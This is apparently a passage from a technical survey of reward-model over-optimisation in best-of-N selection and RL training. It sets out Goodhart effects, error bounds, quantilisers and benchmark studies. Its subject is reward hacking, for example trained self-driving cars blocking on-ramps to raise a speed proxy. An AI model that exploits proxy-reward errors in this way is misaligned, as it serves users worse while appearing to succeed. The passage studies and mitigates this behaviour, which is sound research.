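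*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same expression as an upper limit. It shows that when quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy can gain more than KL/t + tσ²/2, whatever positive value t takes. The tightest such limit is σ√(2 × KL), which holds even for a policy trained on perfect scores. At 4.55 nats, the divergence of best-of-256, this limit is 3.02 standard deviations. With a 75% accurate reward model, ideal RL would gain 2.13 standard deviations and best-of-256 gains 2.00.

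### Right-or-wrong answers

The normal model suits qualities that come in degrees, such as clarity. But a solution to a maths problem is either right or wrong, and some scorers give only a pass or a fail. In these cases, we can calculate the point at which more draws stop helping.

Let p be the share of the reference model's answers that are correct. The scorer passes a share α of the wrong answers (false positives) and fails a share μ of the correct ones (misses). Best-of-N picks at random among the answers that pass, or among all of them if none passes. As N grows, it becomes almost certain that at least one answer passes. The chosen answer is then simply a random passing answer, and the chance that it is correct is the scorer's *precision*, the share of passing answers that are correct:

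ceiling = p(1 − μ) / (p(1 − μ) + (1 − p)α)

Extra draws add more passing answers, but the scorer has no way of telling them apart.

Say a scorer passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of correct ones. Given one correct and one wrong answer, it ranks the correct one higher when the correct one passes and the wrong one fails, which happens 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time. The two answers tie another 26% of the time. Counting each tie as half gives a pairwise accuracy of 85%. The table compares this scorer with a perfect checker on two kinds of problem.

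| Draws | 20% of samples correct: this scorer | 20% correct: perfect checker | 2% of samples correct: this scorer | 2% correct: perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 46% | 59% | 6% | 8% |
| 16 | 66% | 97% | 12% | 28% |
| 256 | 67% | 100% | 14% | 99% |

On the easier problems, the scorer's accuracy levels off at 67%, and 16 draws nearly reach that. On the harder ones, it levels off at 14%, although 256 draws nearly always include a correct answer. At the ceiling, the odds of selecting a correct answer are the original odds multiplied by (1 − μ)/α, which is 8 here. Odds of 1 to 4 on the easier problems become 2 to 1, but odds of 1 to 49 on the harder ones only become 8 to 49. Selection therefore has the lowest ceiling on hard problems, where a developer would most like it to work.

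Pairwise accuracy doesn't determine the ceiling, because it weights the two error rates equally. With ties counted as half, it equals 1 − (α + μ)/2. A scorer with 1% false positives and 29% misses also has 85% accuracy, but its ceiling on the harder problems is 59% instead of 14%. With 20% false positives and 10% misses, accuracy is still 85%, but the ceiling is 8%.

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that false positives, even without any misses, keep accuracy below 100% however many answers the system draws, while misses without false positives only slow its approach to 100%.

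They also list error rates for several process reward models, which grade each step of a solution separately. Qwen-PRM-7B passes 95% of correct steps but also 69% of incorrect ones. GenPRM-7B passes 52% of correct steps and 26% of incorrect ones. By the formula above, both have a pairwise accuracy of about 63%, but Qwen-PRM-7B could multiply the odds of a correct step by at most 1.4, and GenPRM-7B by at most 2.0. These figures treat the graders as pass/fail. A selector can use the underlying scores instead, and may do better if the highest scores are more reliable than a pass alone.

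### The curves of Gao and colleagues

In both calculations, more draws either improve real quality or stop making a difference. In experiments with trained reward models, more draws have sometimes lowered it. The first systematic study of this effect, from 2022, used models from the GPT-3 family.

Gao and colleagues needed far more quality judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as their gold model. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, marking the response with the higher gold score in each pair as better. They trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, with best-of-N and with RL, and tracked how the gold score changed.

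The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This later stage is *over-optimisation*. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-N: gain = d × (a − b × d)

RL: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β is unrelated to the KL penalty.) Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from results up to N = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to N = 60,000. They chose the RL formula because it fitted better than the alternatives, and they note that it probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

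Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-N, the peak is at d = a/(2b), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. The divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, so if the peak were at N = 100, the gain would not reach zero until N was about 5 million. For RL, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain falls to zero at 7.4 times the divergence. RL can reach that point much more easily, because in these experiments its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

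Larger reward models did better. With the language model and the amount of data held fixed, the constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. As the reward model grew, *b* shrank, which weakened the decline. For RL, a single value of *a* fitted all the sizes. More training data also helped, though less regularly, and below about 2,000 comparisons reward models of every size were barely better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

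RL needed much more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to reach its peak and to fall from it. The ideal formulas don't predict this, since the ideal RL policy gets the highest possible average score for its divergence. Real training can also change a model in ways that increase the divergence without affecting the score. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. When they plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked more alike, and RL reached the higher peak. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

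The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can be less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a small proxy returned "A sponge". Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, which had a much lower gold score. Best-of-30,000 returned a description of a pothole, which had a higher gold score than the sponge, though most people would probably prefer the sponge. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, so it misses any further gap between the gold model and human judgement.

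### Why independent noise can't explain a decline

With normal noise, the gain is about 1.4 × ρ × d, a straight line that corresponds to b = 0. Noise lowers the slope, but it can't bend the line downwards. Increasing N only moves the winner to higher score quantiles, so the selected quality can fall only if the average true quality of responses falls somewhere as the score rises.

*Whether or Where?* shows that expected quality never falls as the score rises if the noise is independent and normal, even if quality itself isn't normal. At any score, the slope of average quality against score equals the variance of quality among responses with that score, divided by the variance of the noise, and neither variance can be negative. Expected quality also never falls with any other independent noise whose density has a concave logarithm, such as Laplace noise, which has an exponential tail on each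 side. The pass/fail scorer doesn't cause a decline either, as long as correct answers pass more often than wrong ones.

A fall in true quality is therefore evidence of a different kind of error, such as one that is heavy-tailed or concentrated among the highest scores. Gao and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their curves. They attribute the gap between the slope of the proxy score and the constant a to regressional Goodhart, and the constant b mostly to *extremal Goodhart*, in which optimisation pushes responses beyond the range where the reward model learned its rules. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and selection or training will then favour answers that are far too long. The error then depends on the response's length and is largest in the responses that optimisation favours.

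### What later experiments found

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with openly available models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 1.3 billion. Under RL, the gold score again rose and then fell. With best-of-N, the fall was hard to observe within their limit of 12,500 draws, and it showed clearly only after they randomly flipped a quarter of the training labels. This is consistent with the argument about independent noise in the scores, because a reward model trained on wrong labels can learn false patterns, and its errors then depend on features of the text.

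Their results also cast doubt on using loss on held-out pairs to predict the decline. Gao and colleagues had suspected that two reward models with equal loss would be equally robust under optimisation, and had found weak evidence for this. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. The one with the highest loss showed no over-optimisation, while others with lower losses did. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, too, reward models of similar accuracy differed in whether the gold score fell.

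Aouad and colleagues revisited the effect of training data size, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean law. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and drew up to 8,192 responses per prompt. Each proxy's highest gold score over all values of N grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this fit explained 99% of the variation. The plain logarithm fit almost as well there, and slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the square-root form is less certain than the general finding that returns diminish steeply.

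Their explanation treats optimisation as picking the best of many normal draws using a limited number of comparisons. A divergence of K nats corresponds roughly to choosing among e^K responses. Comparisons can identify the best response only among responses they provide information about, so once K exceeds the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, further optimisation has no reliable information to guide it. In this theory, increasing the data from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit on the gain by only about a tenth.

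Gold models don't show how often quality declines when it is measured without another reward model. *Whether or Where?* examined 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of responses was at least as accurate as the average response. The six exceptions all involved a programming task, MBPP+. On that task, accuracy with Eurus-RM-7B peaked at two draws and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by 32. Selecting with three other reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters, reduced accuracy from the second draw onwards, and the loss by 32 draws was between 7.6 and 17.1 points. This kind of test can't rule out a decline at larger N, because a flaw confined to the top thousandth of responses will rarely appear among 32.

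## Which errors cost most, and what can low error guarantee?

As in the earlier example with 100 responses, suppose a reward model ranks everything perfectly, except that it gives the worst 1% of responses the highest scores. Its pairwise error is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 1.98%, so its accuracy is about 98%. But best-of-N returns one of these responses whenever the N draws include any, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N. That is 15% at N = 16, 47% at N = 64 and 92% at N = 256.

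The *win rate* is the chance that the selected response is truly better than a random response from the reference model, counting ties as half. With this reward model, the win rate is 50% with one draw, peaks at about 82% with nine or ten, and falls to 52% with 64 and 8% with 256.

Now suppose that the best 1% of responses get the lowest scores and everything else is in the right order. Pairwise accuracy is again 98%, but this mistake is almost harmless. Best-of-256 has a win rate of 98.6%, against 99.6% for a perfect scorer, because many very good responses remain.

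### Where in the ranking an error matters

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, derive a formula that covers both cases. They assume that the true quality of the reference model's responses is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, which means measuring quality by rank, and that the scores are the same values in a different order. A response's score is then its score quantile u, and a policy's average true quality equals its win rate.

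Write q(u) for the true quality of the response at score quantile u. For the ideal RL policy with penalty β, the formula is

win rate = average of q(u) × exp(u/β) / (β × (exp(1/β) − 1))

where the average runs over all u from 0 to 1. The exponential factor is the RL weight from before. The KL divergence depends only on β, since shuffling the scores among responses doesn't change how the scores are distributed. Two reward models can therefore move the policy equally far from the reference model and differ only in q(u), the quality of what they place at each level of the ranking.

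The table applies the formula to six orderings. The KL divergences for the four values of β are 0.5, 1.8, 3.2 and 4.5 nats. Best-of-N with N = 1/β gives similar results, because its weights are almost the same when scores are quantiles and N is large.

| Ordering | Pairwise accuracy | β = 1/4 | β = 1/16 | β = 1/64 | β = 1/256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100% | 77% | 94% | 98% | 100% |
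| Worst 10% in reverse order | 99% | 77% | 94% | 98% | 100% |
| Best 10% in reverse order | 99% | 77% | 92% | 92% | 90% |
| Worst 1% moved to the top | 98% | 74% | 80% | 52% | 8% |
| Best 10% correct, the rest reversed | 19% | 47% | 78% | 98% | 100% |
| Worst 10% correct, the rest reversed | 19% | 32% | 16% | 12% | 10% |

Under strong optimisation, a reward model that gets 19% of pairs right can do as well as a perfect one, while one that gets 98% right can produce very bad results. The 19% model does badly under weak optimisation, though, because the policy still draws many of its responses from below the top tenth.

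Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-optimisation comes mainly from inaccuracy in the high-reward region. They find that ordering the top 40% of responses correctly is enough for a nearly optimal win rate, however the rest are ordered. "High-reward" could mean either high true quality or a high score, but the weight in the formula depends on the score. Confusing excellent responses with very good ones lowers the win rate only a little, and reversing the whole top tenth lowers it by at most ten percentage points, so the most harmful error is giving a poor response a top score.

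### An experiment with better rubrics

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much the top region matters in real training. Their reward models were *rubrics*, lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, such as whether a medical answer names the correct diagnosis. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, and a smaller language model checked each response against them. A response's score was the weighted share of criteria it met.

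The researchers then refined the rubrics by asking GPT-4.1 for criteria that would distinguish between two responses. Some pairs came from a good model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) and others from a great one (Gemini 2.5 Pro). In the most elaborate version, they repeated the process with pairs from a varied set of top models. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base against each set of rubrics with GRPO, a common RL algorithm, and had GPT-4.1 compare the trained models' responses with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

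The table gives the rubrics' accuracy on response pairs from the stronger Qwen model and on pairs from the weaker base model, followed by the trained policies' win rates in three domains.

| Rubrics | Accuracy, stronger pairs | Accuracy, weaker pairs | General win rate | Health win rate | Finance win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
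| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four great, varied pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

(Ties count as errors, which helps to explain the accuracies below 50%.)

Refining the rubrics with one good pair improved accuracy more on weak responses, while refining them with one great pair improved it more on strong responses. Training against the rubrics from the great pair produced the better policy in all three domains. In longer runs on health and finance, policies trained on the initial rubrics or on rubrics refined with a single pair peaked early and then declined. Policies trained on repeatedly refined rubrics avoided this decline for much longer.

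The last two rows fit the theory less well. Adding variety slightly lowered accuracy on the stronger pairs, yet the policies improved, so accuracy on strong responses can't fully explain the improvement. The theory concerns the upper tail of the policy in training, but the stronger pairs came from a different model. And because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the policies, the experiment measures agreement with GPT-4.1. The researchers chose this design to rule out a mismatch between rubric writer and judge. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, also rose, from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the varied ones.

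### Rare, extreme errors and the KL penalty

Developers usually rely on the KL penalty to keep a policy away from responses that the reward model misjudges. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the errors in the scores have a heavier-than-exponential tail.

For example, suppose the probability that a response scores above x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1. One response in a billion then scores above 1,000, and those responses average 1,500. A policy that produces them 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference model has an average score about 15 points higher than the reference model's. Its KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.15 nats. The policy makes these responses ten million times more likely, but the log of that ratio, about 16, applies to only 1% of its outputs.

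A more extreme policy can make the same gain with less divergence. One in 10^15 responses scores above 100,000, and these responses average 150,000. Producing them 0.01% of the time again adds 15 points, but with a divergence of only 0.0024 nats. By favoring still rarer, higher-scoring responses, a policy can gain any number of points with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero, so no value of β prevents this. If scores were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a gain of 15 points would need more than 110 nats.

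If the extreme scores come from errors, the gain is worthless. The second policy gives users the same responses as the reference model 99.99% of the time, so its average true quality is practically unchanged unless quality itself has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although in the simplest case the policy ends up no better or worse than the reference model. By contrast, they show that when errors are independent and have a thin enough tail, as normal noise does, average true quality keeps rising as β falls, for as long as the reference model can produce better responses.

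In practice, RL training would never sample a response that has a 1 in 10^15 chance of appearing, and a finite set of responses can't have heavy-tailed scores in the strict sense. Whether scores look heavy-tailed matters only over the range that training can reach.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random token strings were close to normal, as were Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify. The researchers also ran an automated search for high-scoring strings. The best one scored about 1.9 points above the average Llama text, but Llama would produce it with a probability of about exp(−1,340). Making it 1% of the output would raise the average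 score by only 0.02 points, while adding 13 nats of KL divergence from Llama's original output distribution.

This suggests that the errors of these two models don't have heavy tails, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. If the same is true of other reward models, heavy tails can't explain the falling curves that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think a more likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality.

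### Errors that depend on quality

A small change to the normal-noise model can make average quality fall as the score rises. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores responses exactly, except for middling ones with quality between −1 and 1, where it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. This noise has a thin tail and is unbiased at every level of quality. But responses with a score of 2 have an average quality of 0.87, and those with a score of 4 have an average quality of only 0.29. Responses with a quality of 4 are so rare that nearly all scores of 4 belong to middling responses with large positive noise.

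A reward model could plausibly behave like this if it scored clear successes and failures accurately but the rest more or less at random. Detecting the problem would require checking whether the spread of its errors differs between kinds of response, because checking whether the errors average out to zero wouldn't reveal it.

Dependence between errors and quality doesn't always do harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study the case in which quality and error are jointly normal and correlated. Among responses that score above a high threshold m, average quality is then approximately

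m × (Var(quality) + Cov(quality, error)) / Var(score)

The numerator is the covariance between quality and score. It is positive whenever the reward model beats chance on random pairs, so under this assumption, optimising harder against any such model always improves quality. A negative correlation between error and quality can make the selected responses better than their scores suggest.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example with the worst possible outcome. Quality G follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and each response's error is 1 plus an exponential variable with mean 1/G, so bad responses tend to have large errors. Among responses that score above 100, the average quality is about 0.01, and it approaches zero, the minimum, as the threshold rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this a strong Goodhart effect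 because optimisation is harmful. In a weak one, it is merely useless. The overall distribution of errors is heavy-tailed here, as in the catastrophic case. But when Majka and El-Mhamdi made that tail lighter, quality fell faster, because large errors then came from even worse responses. The damage therefore depends on which responses have the large errors as well as on the shape of the tail.

### No guarantee for every policy

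Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward *unhackable* if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They show that this is almost impossible to achieve if every policy is allowed.

Suppose three responses have true qualities 0, 1 and 2 and scores 0, 1 and 3, so the pairwise accuracy is 100%. A policy that always gives the middle response has an average score of 1 and an average quality of 1. A policy that gives the best response 40% of the time and the worst 60% of the time has a higher average score, 1.2, but a lower average quality, 0.8.

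Best-of-N and the ideal RL policy would never make this change, because when scores are perfectly ordered, the weight they give an output rises with its true quality. The covariance between quality and weight therefore can't be negative. Useful guarantees thus apply to specific ways of using the score and to specific kinds of error.

### What pairwise error guarantees

For best-of-N, Sriraman and Block start from the fact that no response's weight exceeds N. For any response y, let D(y) be the probability that the reward model misranks y against a random response from the reference model. The pairwise error, ε, is the average of D over the reference model's responses. Selection can raise this average by a factor of at most N, so the reward model misranks the selected response in at most a fraction Nε of such comparisons.

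According to the scores, the selected response beats a random one with probability N/(N + 1). So

true win rate ≥ N/(N + 1) − Nε

The bound holds for every pattern of errors. For the reward model that puts the worst 1% on top, the true loss from errors is a bit under half of what the bound allows when N is small. The table compares the two. Its last column is for a different guarantee, discussed below, that uses squared error.

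| Draws | Win rate according to scores | True win rate | Loss from errors | Limit from pairwise error | Limit from squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 77% | 3 points | 8 points | 20 points |
| 16 | 94% | 80% | 14 points | 32 points | 40 points |
| 64 | 98% | 52% | 46 points | 127 points | 80 points |
| 256 | 100% | 8% | 91 points | 507 points | 159 points |

The bound is uninformative once it exceeds 100 points, which happens at small N for real reward models. With a pairwise accuracy of 85%, it allows a loss of 30 points at N = 2, more than selection gains. It guarantees an improvement over a random response only if the accuracy is above about 92%, and then only for a few draws. The bound is loose for very small N, and a direct calculation shows that best-of-2 always improves the win rate if the accuracy is above 75%. Real errors are presumably less harmful than the worst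 case, but we can't establish that from the pairwise error alone.

Sriraman and Block also compare best-of-N with any better policy that one might hope to match. Their Theorem 3 limits the shortfall in win rate to two terms, up to a constant factor:

Nε × log(1/ε) + excess mass at the cap N/log(1/ε)

The *excess mass* measures how badly the reference model covers the better policy. It is the total amount by which the better policy's probabilities exceed a cap, set at M times the reference model's probabilities. Suppose the better policy returns only the best 1% of the reference model's responses, each 100 times as often as the reference model does. Half of its probability is then in excess at M = 50, and none is at M = 100. The best N balances the first term of the bound, which rises with N because of errors in the scores, against the second, which falls because more draws are more likely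 to include a good response.

In the worst case, no method that draws responses from the reference model and uses only their scores can do much better than best-of-N with a well-chosen N. Theorem 4 shows that for any such method, there is a set of responses, with a probability of at most ε, that are better than their scores suggest and that the method rarely returns. A comparison policy designed with knowledge of this set could return those responses far more often. The resulting shortfall matches the upper bound up to a logarithmic factor. Choosing N well requires some knowledge of ε and of the reference model's coverage.

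Both results define the win rate against the reference model's own responses. Public leaderboards often use a different opponent, such as a fixed strong model. Sriraman and Block show that the error term grows by at most a factor of L if this opponent is at most L times as likely as the reference model to produce any given response.

### Selecting from the top scores at random

To stop the error term from growing with N, Sriraman and Block propose choosing at random from the top 1/M of scores instead of always taking the highest. In practice, one draws N responses, keeps the best N/M of them (rounded up), and returns one of these at random. AI safety researchers know this kind of rule as a quantiliser. As N grows, each response's probability rises by a factor of at most about M, and the shortfall in win rate is at most about

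Mε + excess mass at the cap M + 1/N

Extra draws now only make the result more reliable. With the worst 1% of responses ranked on top and M = 10, these terrible responses make up a tenth of the top tenth, so the method returns a terrible response 10% of the time even with a million draws. Its win rate is 86%, compared with 8% for best-of-256 and 82% for best-of-N at its peak.

Random selection gives up some quality if the scores are reliable. With a perfect scorer and M = 10, the win rate can't exceed 95%. The method also depends on a good choice of M. In this example, it would return only the terrible responses at M = 100 or more. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice when developers don't need performance to hold up as N increases further.

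### Win rate and average quality

A win rate gives a narrow loss and a catastrophic one the same weight. Suppose the ordinary responses in the 1% example are worth between 0 and 1, and each terrible one is worth −100. At N = 16, the selected response still beats a random one 80% of the time, but its average value is about −14, compared with −0.5 without selection.

Increasing the damage can make the loss in average value arbitrarily large while the pairwise error stays at 2%. Sriraman and Block prove more generally (Proposition 3) that if rewards have no upper limit, the shortfall in expected reward can be arbitrarily large for any selection method, however small the pairwise error and the excess mass.

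We therefore need an assumption about the size of the errors to guarantee anything about average quality. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume that true quality and scores lie on the same bounded scale and that the average squared error over the reference model's responses is small. Let e be the square root of this average. The squared weights of best-of-N average at most N, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the errors can change the average quality of selected responses by at most √N × e. In the 1% example, e is 0.10 when measured in quantiles, which gives the last column of the table above.

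Under these assumptions, best-of-N is suboptimal. Huang and colleagues measure coverage as the ratio of a response's probability under a better policy to its probability under the reference model, averaged over the better policy's responses. If this average is moderate, the best possible method's shortfall is proportional to e, while best-of-N's can be proportional to e^(2/3), even with the best N. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an e of 0.01 would mean a shortfall of 0.01 for the best method and 0.05 for best-of-N with about 20 draws.

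Best-of-N does worse because N must be large enough to find the rare responses that a better policy favours, but every increase also gives more weight to responses with inflated scores. Huang and colleagues separate these two effects with a method they call inference-time pessimism. It weights each response by (score − λ)/β, or by zero if its score is below λ, where λ is set so that the weights average 1. Above λ, the weights rise linearly with the score rather than exponentially, as they do in RL with a KL penalty, so a response with an inflated score gains much less. For a fixed β, the guarantee holds for any sufficiently large number of draws.

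These conclusions seem to contradict those of Sriraman and Block, although Adam Block is an author of both papers. The difference is in what they assume and what they try to maximise:

| | Sriraman and Block | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the reward model | Share of misranked pairs | Average squared error |
| Goal | High win rate | High average true quality |
| Effect of rescaling the scores | None | Changes the error |
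| Best-of-N with the best N | Optimal up to a logarithm | Suboptimal in general |
| Best-of-N with too many draws | Quality can fall | Quality can fall |

A small pairwise error does not imply a small squared error, or vice versa. Doubling every score preserves the order but can create a large squared error. If many responses are almost equally good, tiny errors can scramble their order, which produces a large pairwise error but a negligible squared one. The hard cases for best-of-N also differ. Huang and colleagues use rare responses with large differences in reward, which hardly affect a win rate. Sriraman and Block show that inference-time pessimism can be far from optimal when win rate is the goal.

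A win rate is easier to justify for creative writing or ordinary conversation, where people can only compare responses. For advice that could occasionally do serious harm, average quality is the more sensible goal, even if its scale is partly arbitrary, because a selector can have a high win rate and still give some people very harmful answers.

The two analyses agree when answers are simply right or wrong. Win rate and average quality are then equivalent, and both analyses find best-of-N near-optimal with a suitable N. This may explain the modest results in Huang and colleagues' experiments, which used maths and multiple-choice questions. With 8,192 draws from the model Phi-3-Mini and a weak 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy on school maths problems by 5.6% relative to the reference model, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With a stronger 7-billion-parameter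 reward model, best-of-N gained 13.1% and the pessimistic method 12.4%. Many of the other differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues tuned its β but kept N fixed for best-of-N.

### What correlation guarantees

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the correlation between score and true quality among the reference model's outputs. Its first example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short travel times as long as everyone drives normally. Cars trained to maximise average speed, however, blocked the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway sped up, but the cars stuck behind them stood still, and total travel time rose to about 25 times its original level.

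The correlation held only for normal driving. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points out that, under this definition, a good proxy can diverge from the true reward by any amount in situations the reference policy never visits.

A guarantee is still possible for policies that stay close enough to the reference model. Measure scores and qualities in standard deviations from their averages, and let r be their correlation. The score is then r × quality + √(1 − r²) × error, where the error has a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated with quality. Reweighting changes the average error by its covariance with the weights, which can't exceed the standard deviation of the weights. Solving for quality gives

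gain in quality ≥ (gain in score − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Here χ² is the variance of the weights, also called the chi-squared divergence from the reference model. For best-of-N it equals (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), which grows roughly as N/2. The KL divergence grows far more slowly, so a policy that has moved far from the reference model by χ² may seem to have moved much less by KL.

The table gives the gain in quality, in standard deviations, that this formula guarantees if the scores are normally distributed. Each accuracy corresponds to the given correlation under the normal-noise model.

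| Correlation (pairwise accuracy) | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 | Best-of-64 | Best-of-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 (75%) | 0.32 | none | none | none |
| 0.89 (85%) | 0.58 | 0.61 | none | none |
| 0.99 (95%) | 0.86 | 1.36 | 1.49 | 1.08 |

With independent normal noise, the reward model with 75% accuracy gained 1.25 standard deviations from best-of-16. If we know only the correlation, best-of-16 may not improve the result at all. At 95% accuracy, some improvement is guaranteed for dozens of draws, but that guarantee also shrinks eventually as the number of draws grows.

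For RL, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest replacing the KL penalty with one on the square root of χ², so that training maximises a lower bound on the improvement in quality. The new penalty discourages a policy much more strongly from making rare responses common. In their test on a language model, with a larger reward model standing in for true quality, using either penalty mattered far more than which one was used. The reference model had a true score of 16.4, and training without a penalty lowered it to 9.2. At the best setting of each penalty, the KL version reached 16.8 and the χ² version 16.9, but this difference was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty.

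## How well do benchmark scores predict what selection and training produce?

Worst-case guarantees don't show how reward models usually behave. To find out, researchers measure the benchmark accuracy of a set of reward models, use each one to select responses or train a policy, and check whether the more accurate reward models gave better results. These experiments are expensive, and developers use benchmarks largely to avoid that expense. Accuracy is also convenient to measure because, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* points out, it requires only preference labels, not true quality scores.

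Researchers usually report the results as correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and Spearman's applies the same formula to ranks. Kendall's τ is the easiest to interpret for someone choosing between two reward models because, ignoring ties, the model with the higher benchmark score gives the better result in a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of pairs.

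### Reward models that take turns as the truth

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, by Wen, Lou and colleagues, describes the most controlled of these experiments. The researchers trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 105,000 preference pairs, flipping a different share of the labels for each model. Each reward model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. The researchers measured accuracy as how often the proxy and gold models agreed on RewardBench's response pairs.

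The team then optimised the same Llama model against every reward model, once with best-of-1,280 and once with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard RL algorithm) without a KL penalty. Best-of-N alone required scoring about 35 million responses. They measured success by dividing the gain in gold score from optimising the proxy by the gain from optimising the gold model directly. A value of 1 means the proxy worked as well as the gold model, and 0 means it brought no improvement.

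| Relationship between accuracy and success | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Pairs of proxies in which the more accurate one did better | 83% | 73% |

The last row follows from Kendall's correlation. Accuracy is therefore a useful guide in this setting, but it often fails to identify the best reward model. Wen and colleagues found where the policy from the most accurate proxy ranked among the nine and averaged the reciprocals of these ranks, so first place counts as 1 and second as 0.5. The average was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO. Picking a proxy at random would give 0.31.

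The design also tests whether accuracy alone determines success. Swapping which of two reward models serves as the gold model doesn't change how often they agree, so accuracy stays the same. If accuracy determined success, success would stay the same too. In the measured results it did not, and PPO produced more extreme values than best-of-N. The choice of gold model also affected over-optimisation. When the gold model was the one trained on unflipped labels, the gold score hardly fell as N grew. When the gold model was one trained with 15% of labels flipped, the gold score fell for nearly every proxy, although the accuracies were similar.

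The 90 combinations are far from independent, because they come from only ten reward models. Those ten differ only in how many labels the researchers flipped at random, whereas commercial and open reward models differ in their data, size and design. In another best-of-N test, the team trained reward models on increasingly large portions of the data. Accuracy predicted success much less well for these models than for reward models of different sizes trained on the same data. The team suggests that the models trained on different amounts of data were too similar in accuracy. They also tested a set of open reward models using best-of-32, with GPT-4o as the judge. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores again tended to give better results, but models with similar scores still gave noticeably different results.

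### Best-of-N with 113 reward models

Malik and colleagues ran the largest test of best-of-N as part of their work on RewardBench 2. They drew 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model that had not yet had preference training, on seven sets of tasks covering maths, coding, factual questions, instruction following, reasoning and chat. For each prompt, each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest. The Pearson correlation between a reward model's average RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of the responses it selected was 0.87.

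If both quantities are normally distributed, the arcsine formula that converts correlation into pairwise accuracy applies here too. Of two reward models drawn at random from the 113, the one with the higher benchmark score would then select better responses about 84% of the time.

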